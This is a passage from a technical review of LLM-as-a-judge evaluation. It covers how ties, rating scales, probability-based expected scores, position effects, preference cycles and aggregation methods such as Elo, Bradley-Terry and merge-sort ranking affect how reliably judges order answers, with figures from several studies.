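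A judge can rate the same item differently even at temperature 0. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, sent each rating prompt twice to seven judges at that setting. The two ratings matched between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the test. GPT-5.4 gave the same rating both times for 86% of summaries rated from 1 to 5 and 74% of chatbot answers rated from 1 to 10.

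One remedy is to rate each item several times and take the average. If G and H are each rated five times, their averages tie only if all ten ratings are 4, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Close pairs need many more ratings. If H instead got a 4 with probability 80% and a 5 with probability 20%, its expected score would be 4.2 against G's 4.3, and the judge would have to rate each answer about 100 times for G to have the higher average 95% of the time.

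Ties are also easier to remove than to resolve correctly. When Landesberg averaged five ratings per answer, the share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the new winners were evidently little better than random picks. Rating every answer once, then rating the top two again only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per question instead of 20.

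### Reading the whole distribution

Where a provider reveals the probabilities, a single call is enough to calculate the expected score, which would otherwise have to be estimated from many repeated ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested how much using the expected score helps, with four judge models and two sets of answer pairs with known preferences. One set had 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models, and the other had 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, and ties received half credit.

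They applied the same idea to comparisons. They gave each judge every pair in both orders. The usual method takes the more likely verdict from each call, so conflicting verdicts make a tie. The alternative averages the probabilities from both calls before choosing a verdict, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other.

These are the accuracies for two of the judges when they answered without writing an explanation first:

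| Judge and format | RewardBench, most likely answer | RewardBench, whole distribution | MT-Bench, most likely answer | MT-Bench, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ratings | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o, comparisons | 89.7% | 90.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ratings | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparisons | 58.9% | 68.6% | 63.0% | 76.5% |

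Across all the judges, prompts and categories of question, using the whole distribution was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

Using the judge's whole distribution over answers, instead of its single answer, also removes about half of the advantage of comparisons for GPT-4o. Their lead over ratings shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.5 on RewardBench, and from 5.1 to 2.7 on MT-Bench. For Llama on MT-Bench, ratings overtake comparisons. With single answers, Llama's best results are 76.2% for comparisons, which it does better if it explains itself first, and 74.9% for ratings. With whole distributions, its best results are 80.0% for comparisons and 81.5% for ratings. A study that records only the number the judge writes may therefore mistake the effect of discarding the rest of the distribution for a weakness of the rating format.

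Nearly all of the gain for ratings comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the expected scores ordered 72% of those correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Gaining 22 points on 17% of the pairs raises overall accuracy by nearly 4 points, almost exactly the improvement in the table. On the pairs that weren't tied, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

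Expected scores can reverse an order as well as break ties. An answer with a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 1 has a most likely rating of 5 but an expected score of 3.2, below an answer that is certain to get a 4. Whether this reversal is right depends on what the ratings mean, since averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried penalising answers whose ratings had a long downward tail, which often helped, but by less than a point.

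The method works less well if the judge writes an explanation before rating. The rating then depends on the one line of argument in that explanation, and most of the probability falls on a single rating. For GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench, an explanation cut the average standard deviation of the distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to 0–1. The expected score then differs little from the most likely rating, and averaging over several explanations means going back to sampling. Explanations didn't reliably improve the ratings either, and with expected scores the smaller judges were usually more accurate without them.

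Girrbach and colleagues tested two other ways to get a fine-grained score from a single call. The first asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Both this method and the expected score matched or beat ordinary 10-point ratings at picking the preferred answer, by up to 5 points on average. But the probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they tracked graded human scores poorly. The second trains a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations just before it writes the rating. A probe can recover a preference that the output probabilities don't show, but it needs training data and access to the model's internals.

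### Finer scales

A longer scale may be a simpler way to reduce ties. Girrbach and colleagues used both a 5-point and a 10-point scale, and reported how often the preferred answer got a higher rating and how often it got a higher or equal one. The difference between those two figures is the tie rate, and their average is the accuracy with half credit for ties.

| Judge | Ties, 5 points | Ties, 10 points | Accuracy, 5 points | Accuracy, 10 points |
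|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Average of all 12 judges | 53.2% | 35.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |

The longer scale removed a third of the ties but added less than one point of accuracy. A finer scale can only reveal preferences the judge already has. InternLM2.5 20B lost half its ties and gained no accuracy, so its extra distinctions were no better than chance. Llama 3 70B, already one of the most accurate judges, gained the most.

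A much finer scale can make the results worse. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved GPT-4o from a 9-point scale to a 99-point one, without explanations, the most likely ratings tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, up from 17%, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. On the longer scale, the probability gathers in separate peaks at the multiples of 5, so the most likely rating may represent the whole distribution poorly. When they instead rounded the expected score to the nearest whole number, the longer scale reduced ties from 16% to 3% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%.

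Other studies disagree about the best scale length, partly because they measure different things. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Errors were slightly smaller with scales of 0–1 and 0–100 than with 7-point scales (0.44 points against 0.55, after conversion to a 7-point scale). The human scores were averages over 10 or 15 people, and a scale with more values can match an average more closely. TrustJudge, the test of format conflicts described earlier, also gains from finer scales.

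In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges gave exactly the same rating 40% of the time on a 5-point scale and 13% of the time on a 10-point one. Some of that drop is unavoidable when judges have more ratings to choose from. When neighbouring ratings were grouped together, agreement fell only from 70% to 63%. The test had just 30 samples.

None of these three measures how well the ratings order the items. A judge that rates everything one point too low has a large error but still orders the items perfectly. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* found that moving from a 0–100 scale to one from 6.2 to 7.2 shifted 81.5% of ratings by more than 10 points after conversion back to 0–100, but this doesn't show how much the order changed either. A judge that gave 7.0 wherever it would otherwise have given the maximum would change its scores a lot but its order hardly at all.

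Fujinuma does provide evidence that the choice of numbers can change the order. The four scales in that study all had five points and differed only in where they started. These are the rank correlations (Spearman's rho) with human ratings of how coherent the summaries were:

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

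Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, subtracts a multiple of a smaller model's log-probabilities from the large model's. The smaller model is from the same family and shares the large model's bias towards certain numbers, so the subtraction partly cancels that bias. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.39 to 0.44 for Qwen. The method requires access to both models' probabilities, and the judges tested here were small and older. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale.

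### Rubrics and reference items

A rubric describes what each rating means, which should lead the judge to use more of the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a bare prompt with a long one that described the ratings and included rated examples. With the long prompt, agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity and stayed at about 0.96 for sentiment. Most of the effects they measured were small, and a rubric seems to help most where people disagree about what the scale means.

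A judge's ratings depend on the numbers as well as their descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, and then converted the ratings back. When rating summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its original ratings 98% of the time under an unchanged prompt, but only 81% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the drop was smaller, from 86% to 82%. Averaging a normal and a reversed rating makes the result depend less on the direction of the scale, but it requires a second call. Averaging also allows half-points, which can break some ties.

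Telling the model when to give full marks has a stronger effect on its ratings. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* told GPT-5-mini, when rating on the 6.2–7.2 scale, to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For one set of maths problems, the share of ratings that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 65% to 3%. But 95% of the answers then got the maximum, so at least 90% of pairs were tied. The instruction makes ratings from different scales comparable but doesn't help rank the good answers.

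Another way to prevent ties is to include a fixed reference item, an example with a known rating, in every prompt. The judge then rates each answer partly by comparing it with the example, but it may also rely on the example's number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affected the judges' ratings, while the order of the rubric and the labels for the scores mattered less. The order of the answers stays the same if the example shifts every rating by the same amount, but ties can still appear if it pulls the ratings of different answers towards the same number.

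### Comparing the tied pairs

Asking for comparisons is the most direct way to break ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had already rated separately.

| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs left tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over a random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

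The first agreement figure evidently excludes tied pairs, because it is consistent with the other two rows only if it does. Comparisons beat ratings by 6 points on that measure, and by 20 points when ties get half credit.

Most of that lead comes from pairs with tied ratings. In 3,662 of those pairs, one answer had a better reference score, and GPT-5 picked it 78.5% of the time when comparing the two directly. Accuracy was 66% where the reference scores were close and 94% where they were far apart. So GPT-5 could often tell the two answers apart even though it had rated them equally. Landesberg didn't calculate expected scores for these pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference a better reading of the ratings would have recovered. The results in the last row are also inflated for both methods, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot.

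Comparisons did worse than ratings in a stricter test, in which the judge had to choose the best of four answers after comparing all six pairs. Over 100 questions, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible gain with ratings and 12% with comparisons. Over 40 questions, GPT-5 achieved 80% with ratings and 69% with comparisons. These samples are small, and GPT-5's ratings achieved only 21% in the main test, so the results may not be typical. But they suggest that a judge that breaks ties well won't necessarily pick the best answer from a larger set, which depends on how the program combines the comparisons.

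## From comparisons to an order: position effects, cycles and aggregation

A program that ranks items from comparisons usually asks the judge about each pair twice, swapping the positions, and combines the two replies into one result. After comparing all the pairs, it calculates a score for each item and sorts the items by score.

### Combining the two positions

The program can record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, or it can average the judge's probabilities. If the judge picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second, the first rule gives a tie. Under the second rule X wins, because the average is 0.65. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this average. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) used a different rule for one of its judges. When that judge's two verdicts conflicted,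 it rated both answers and the one with the higher rating won, so its ranking rests partly on ratings.

Conflicting verdicts are common, at least with small models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters compare search passages that people had already graded for relevance. One passage in each pair was clearly in a higher class, and the model had to choose without a tie option. These are the results for queries from a 2019 search contest:

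| Judge | Right in both positions | Contradictory | Wrong in both positions | Right when not contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% |

On the 2020 queries, the share of contradictory pairs ranged from 24% to 42%. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because that model's three shares add up to only 94%.

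Qwen has the best figure in the last column, but it also left the most pairs undecided. Exactly one of the two verdicts on a contradictory pair is right, so a single call with the passages in random order would be right half the time on those pairs. If each contradictory pair counts as half right, all four models were right on 72% to 74% of pairs. Asking in both orders mainly helps by showing which verdicts to trust.

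Yu and colleagues interpret a contradiction as a failure to distinguish the passages. The models gave contradictory judgments on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a top-graded passage with an irrelevant one, so the failures weren't confined to close pairs. In about three quarters of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both positions. Random sampling can explain few of these contradictions. Averaging across the two positions doesn't help much, because the combined probability must fall between 0.475 and 0.525.

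### Win counts, Elo and Bradley-Terry

Suppose a judge compares W, X and Y from the ice example ten times per pair, five times in each position, with these made-up results:

| Pair | Result | Share won by the first item | Share predicted by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | W wins 8–2 | 80% | 57% |
| X and Y | X wins 8–2 | 80% | 57% |
| W and Y | Y wins 6–4 | 40% | 63% |

The majority verdicts form a cycle, since W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W. Counting wins still gives an order. W has 12, X has 10 and Y has 8, so W comes first and Y last, even though Y beats W when the two are compared directly.

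The Elo system, which comes from chess, starts every item at the same score, say 1000, and updates two scores after each comparison:

new score = old score + 32 × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − own score)/400))

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and 32 is a common step size. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points. Elo scores also depend on the order of the comparisons. If the program enters the three majority verdicts once each, in the order given above, W finishes last with 998.5 points, and X and Y have about 1000.8 each. If it enters "X beats Y" first and "W beats X" last, X has the lowest score. This sensitivity to order makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but the answers ranked here don't change.

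The Bradley-Terry model uses all the results at once. Fitting it means finding the hidden strengths θ that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so we can set their average to 0. In the example, the strengths are 0.27 for W, 0 for X and −0.27 for Y. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the Elo scale, where neighbouring answers are 47 points apart. These scores give a normal-looking ranking that hides the cycle. The model predicts that W will beat Y 63% of the time, but W won 40%.

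If every verdict in the cycle were 10–0, each answer would have ten wins and all three strengths would be equal. The program would then have to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. If one item wins every comparison, there is no best value for its strength, because a higher value always fits better. Programs usually prevent this with a small penalty on extreme strengths.

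A tie can count as half a win for each item. The Davidson model instead adds a parameter ν for how readily the judge declares a tie. Two equally strong items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and the probability falls as the difference in strength grows. Huang and colleagues used half-wins for their main results and the Davidson model as a check.

### When the choice of method matters

At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the judge has compared every pair equally often, a stronger item always has more predicted wins than a weaker one, so Bradley-Terry and win counts give the same order. The two methods can differ when some pairs are missing, because Bradley-Terry adjusts for the strength of each item's opponents. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues with 50 items and every pair compared, win counts, Bradley-Terry and a third method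 based on random walks were almost equally accurate.

Qian and colleagues had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles, 16 per article, and measured the rank correlation with human scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.36 when they ranked summaries by their average probability of winning, and 0.45 when they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the probabilities. They attribute the gain to Bradley-Terry imposing a single order on all the verdicts. But they compared every pair, and in that case Bradley-Terry gives the same order as averaging the same probabilities. The gain more likely comes from correcting for position, because they averaged the two positions before fitting Bradley-Terry but apparently not before taking the plain average.

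They also fitted the model to simple wins and losses, which discards the judge's confidence. For six of the eight judges, this worked slightly better than using the probabilities, although a probability contains more information. When a judge is very confident in contradictory verdicts, its probabilities may add more noise than information. When they pooled all eight judges, the probabilities did better, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.47, presumably because some of the judges' errors cancelled out.

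### Cycles in practice

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often LLM judges produce cycles. For each instruction, they took answers from three chatbots, had the judge compare every pair in both positions, and averaged the probabilities. The table shows the share of instructions that produced a cycle for four trios of chatbots, which differ in how far apart the chatbots were on an existing leaderboard.

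| The three chatbots | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Close neighbours throughout | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance, even for chatbots of very different quality. On more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the positions changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons. Both judges are old, and their cycle rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

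Position effects explain only some of the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles on instructions where its preference changed with position, but it also produced some where swapping the positions changed none of the three winners. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. In the ice example, a judge might choose W over X for its detail, X over Y for its accuracy and Y over W for its confidence.

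Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced the position effect but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Averaging the preferences from both answer orders cut GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles, perhaps because averaging left many of its preferences close to 50%, where tiny differences decide the winner.

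When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no three of the 20 chatbots still formed a cycle. The preferences still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was both the judge and one of the chatbots, drew 50–50 with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley-Terry would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72%.

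Small mismatches like this matter if a leaderboard compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots as the fixed opponent in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the chatbots on average. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with a human-voted leaderboard from 0.81 to 0.85. With a correction for answer length, the same change raised it from 0.95 to 0.96. The length correction therefore made more difference than the method of aggregation, and the full tournament also had the advantage of many more comparisons.

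### Verdicts that flip on close pairs

Yagubyan asked whether verdicts that change from run to run reflect real differences in quality. Each of the 29 tasks had one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two judges compared each pair 50 times and rated each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, the two answers' mean ratings differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yet about 14% of verdicts flipped. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into unstable verdicts.

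The study does show that a single verdict on a close pair is weak evidence. One verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 87% of cases, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 weren't enough. Repeating a prompt also can't remove errors the prompt itself causes. When Yagubyan reworded the comparison prompt, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests.

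It is weaker evidence about forced choice, because the judges could answer "tie". That was GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer on three tasks. A proper test would compare a prompt that allows ties with one that doesn't.

A small gap in ratings doesn't mean the answers were equally good either. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a gap. The gaps were also about two and four times the average gap that noise alone would produce. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the mean ratings of two equally good answers would differ by about 0.1 on average after 50 ratings each. Yagubyan found no statistically significant difference in ratings, but that test compared all of one model's answers with all of the other's, so it would miss real differences if each model had the better answer on half the tasks.

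The study doesn't show that ratings are steadier either. With a gap of 0.19 and that much noise, a single rating of each answer would put the better-rated answer ahead only about 59% of the time, even on a scale fine enough to avoid ties. Whole-number ratings would often tie. Because 0.19 is an average and individual gaps vary, the 59% isn't exactly comparable with the 87% for verdicts, but an order based on single ratings would probably have been less repeatable.

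Yagubyan's finding that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer is also uncertain. "A" won on 72% of tasks, but the label refers both to the first answer shown and to the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, even though the program shuffled the positions. As Yagubyan acknowledges, GPT-4o-mini may instead have favoured its own answers.

### Stable orders from unstable verdicts

An item's final position depends on many verdicts, so random flips partly cancel out. Suppose a judge compares an item with 279 others, and 14% of the verdicts change between two runs, with changes equally likely in either direction. About 39 verdicts change, but the item's win count typically changes by only about six.

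Pokharel and colleagues' ranking of 698 homeless families is on this scale. Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs, or about 279 comparisons per family. Qwen's judgments had more circular triads than Llama's (about 5% versus about 3%), but its orders agreed more closely between two runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93 versus 0.88. Qwen's lead was smaller for emergency patients, where all three models had a tau of about 0.90.

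More comparisons per item make the order more stable even if the judge is no more consistent. In simulations where the coefficient of consistency ζ was 0.5, the tau between two runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100.

### Whether cycles predict errors

In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations, orders with fewer cycles were also more accurate. But the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model, with the items evenly spaced, so almost all its mistakes were between close neighbours. Under those conditions, the share of triads that are cycles falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of items. With the real judges, the share stayed about the same for short and long lists, so they must also have contradicted themselves on items that were far apart. Position effects may be part of the reason, since the program asked about each pair only once, in random order.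 The results for the real judges cover only how stable the orders were, so they don't show whether orders with fewer cycles were also more accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested the link on real judgments. They had GPT-5 and a smaller judge compare 20 chatbots' answers to 80 questions, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. For each version of a question, they counted the cycles among the chatbots and compared the resulting order with a leaderboard based on human votes. For both judges, versions with more cycles tended to give less accurate orders.

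They then ranked the chatbots separately for each of eight subjects, using only the question versions with the fewest cycles. The average rank correlation with the leaderboard rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for GPT-5 and from 0.83 to 0.86 for the smaller judge. But this filter may work by choosing questions that separate the chatbots clearly, rather than removing bad verdicts. When it had to keep one version of every question, the gain disappeared for both judges. The filter also helped in only five of the eight subjects with each judge.

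Qian and colleagues provide evidence across judges instead of questions. They added a reliability parameter σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/σ)

A large σ means that the judge's probabilities change little with differences between items, so the program gives its verdicts less weight. The program estimates σ from the comparisons alone, without human scores. For the news summaries, judges with higher estimated reliability (1/σ) had fewer cycles, with a correlation of 0.90, and ranked the summaries more accurately on their own, with a correlation of 0.72. There were only eight judges, and weighting them this way improved the pooled ranking by just 0.01. Qian and colleagues also point out that if most of the judges consistently show the same bias, the program will rate them as reliable.

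### Sorting with fewer comparisons

Like quicksort, merge sort saves calls by inferring the order of some pairs from earlier comparisons. It splits the items into small groups, sorts each group, and then merges two sorted groups at a time. To merge them, it repeatedly compares the best remaining item from each group and moves the winner to the end of a merged list. Sorting 16 items this way takes at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

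*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAIRS, a ranking method based on merge sort. When ranking summaries, its simplest version needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo to match human scores equally well. Elo received randomly chosen pairs, whereas merge sort uses earlier verdicts to choose the next pair.

The method depends on transitivity, as the cycle among W, X and Y shows. Suppose the judge always gives the majority verdict for each pair.

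| First comparison | Second comparison | Final order | Pair never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| W beats X | Y beats W | Y, W, X | X and Y |
| X beats Y | W beats X | W, X, Y | W and Y |
| Y beats W | X beats Y | X, Y, W | W and X |

The same verdicts can put any of the three answers first, depending on where the program starts. Each run looks consistent because the program never makes the comparison that would reveal the cycle. In a longer list, an early mistake can also hold back a strong item. If a weak item wrongly ranks above it in the same group, the strong item has to wait until the weak one has won a comparison or their group is the only one left.

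A second version of PAIRS reduces this risk with beam search. When the judge is unsure which item is better, the program tries both possibilities and keeps several partial orders at once. It scores each order by multiplying the probabilities of its neighbouring pairs, and drops the least likely ones. This needs more comparisons. In ten runs with GPT-3.5-turbo on the coherence of news summaries, beam search raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.36 to 0.42. It made no difference with GPT-4-turbo on the same task, which Liu and colleagues attribute to that model being more transitive.

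For a very long list, PAIRS first ranks a sample of about 100 items and then places each remaining item by binary search. It compares the new item with the middle item of the ranked sample, then with the middle item of whichever half it belongs in, and so on, for about seven comparisons per item. Xu and colleagues used a similar method to add new chatbots to a leaderboard, and the results agreed with human votes almost as closely as those of a full tournament. Binary search relies heavily on its first few verdicts, because a mistake in the first comparison sends the item to the wrong half of the list.

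Sorting also doesn't correct for position effects unless the program runs each comparison in both orders. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two orders, the correlation for the summaries rose from 0.26 to 0.33 with the small Mistral 7B model, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 with GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities were often extreme, so averaging had little to correct.

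## How often a model's ratings and comparisons disagree

In an early test, a model's ratings and comparisons disagreed more often than they agreed. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found format disagreements on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

The items were five answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each answer alone from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of answers to the same instruction, once in each order. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when the two orders gave conflicting results. This produced 42,000 pairs with a result in both formats. People also judged 500 pairs, but 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement between the human ratings and comparisons is due to differences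 between people, not formats.

| Result | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Equal ratings, but the comparison has a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but the comparison is a tie | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most disagreements, the model ties two items in one format and picks a winner in the other. It reverses its preference much less often than the overall disagreement rates suggest.

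GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings tied on 57.4% of pairs and its comparisons on 47.1%. With these tie rates, the two formats could have agreed on about 90% of pairs, but they agreed on only 42%, compared with 38% if their results had been unrelated. The number of ties therefore doesn't explain the low agreement. Both formats tied on 27.7% of pairs, close to the 27.0% expected if the two kinds of tie were unrelated, so equal ratings barely helped predict a tied comparison. This is probably because the ties had different causes. Equal ratings were common because most ratings were 5 or 6, while a comparison could be tied because the order in which the two items were shown changed the verdict.

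On pairs where both formats produced a winner, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons favored different answers 38% of the time, and people's did 34% of the time. Even a rate as high as the model's could come from unrelated errors alone, if each format picked the better answer 74% of the time. The reversals also tended to fall on close pairs, since the average gap in ratings was smaller when the two formats disagreed than when they agreed.

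GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs, and those of a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 54%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both answers in view. These gave a different result from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so the disagreement remained even when both formats asked for numbers. Seeing the second answer may have changed how the first was rated. But the test lacks a control. Collecting the separate ratings twice would show how often their results change anyway.

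The format people used to judge answers also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. In their comparisons, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the ratings-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. In their ratings, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model's lead disappeared, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ratings-trained model was better. Ties counted as half a win, so frequent ties in the ratings would also have narrowed any gap.

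### Fewer conflicts with finer ratings

Later figures are lower. In their tests of TrustJudge, Wang and colleagues measured the conflict ratio on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from real users. The answers came from chatbots ranging from GPT-4o to the much weaker Alpaca-13B, and the researchers balanced the set so that good and bad answers were equally common. Each judge rated answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the verdicts from the two orders differed, the researchers recorded a tie. A tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a conflict.

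The table also shows the ratio for two finer kinds of rating. G-Eval, an existing method, uses expected scores. TrustJudge uses similar scores on a 100-point scale, after normalizing the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Judge | Whole-number ratings | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
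| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.8% | 53.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a conflict ratio of 24% in this test, compared with 58% in Bansal and colleagues' test. The model versions may differ, but the difference in answers is a more likely reason. Bansal and colleagues used only answers from Alpaca-7B, which mostly got similar ratings, while a pair with one answer from GPT-4o and one from Alpaca-13B is easy to order in either format. A conflict ratio therefore depends on the items as well as the judge, and the lower figure isn't evidence that judges improved between 2023 and 2025.

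Most of TrustJudge's improvement comes from using the probabilities, since G-Eval, which also uses them, has a ratio within 2 percentage points of TrustJudge's for the first four judges. For Llama 3.1 70B, taking the expected score on the 5-point scale lowered the ratio from 23.3% to 17.1%, and the ratio with the 100-point scale was 17.9%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, expected scores lowered the ratio only from 24.4% to 24.0%, and it was 22.1% with the 100-point scale.

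Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicts mainly to ties caused by coarse ratings. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show how many of the conflicts were ties and how many were reversals, where the two formats named opposite winners. Breaking a tie in the ratings can remove a conflict without changing any reversals. The conflicts that remain under TrustJudge (15% to 29% for the first four judges) can't be mostly ties between ratings, because expected scores are rarely exactly equal. They could still be tied comparisons, which now conflict with almost any pair of expected scores. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend treating two expected scores as equal when they differ by a very small amount.

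TrustJudge reduced conflicts but didn't make the ratings much better. On the 5-point scale, its score was closer to the reference than the whole-number rating in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, where 50% would mean no improvement. On the 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 56%.

The last judge in the table is a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that learned to reason at length from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its conflict ratio is twice that of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Its comparisons also violated transitivity in 45% of groups of four answers, compared with 20% for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge. It seems to be a worse judge generally, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning models as a class. Feng and colleagues found that the comparisons of a larger open model,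 gpt-oss-120b, became somewhat more consistent when it reasoned for longer.

### Easy and hard pairs

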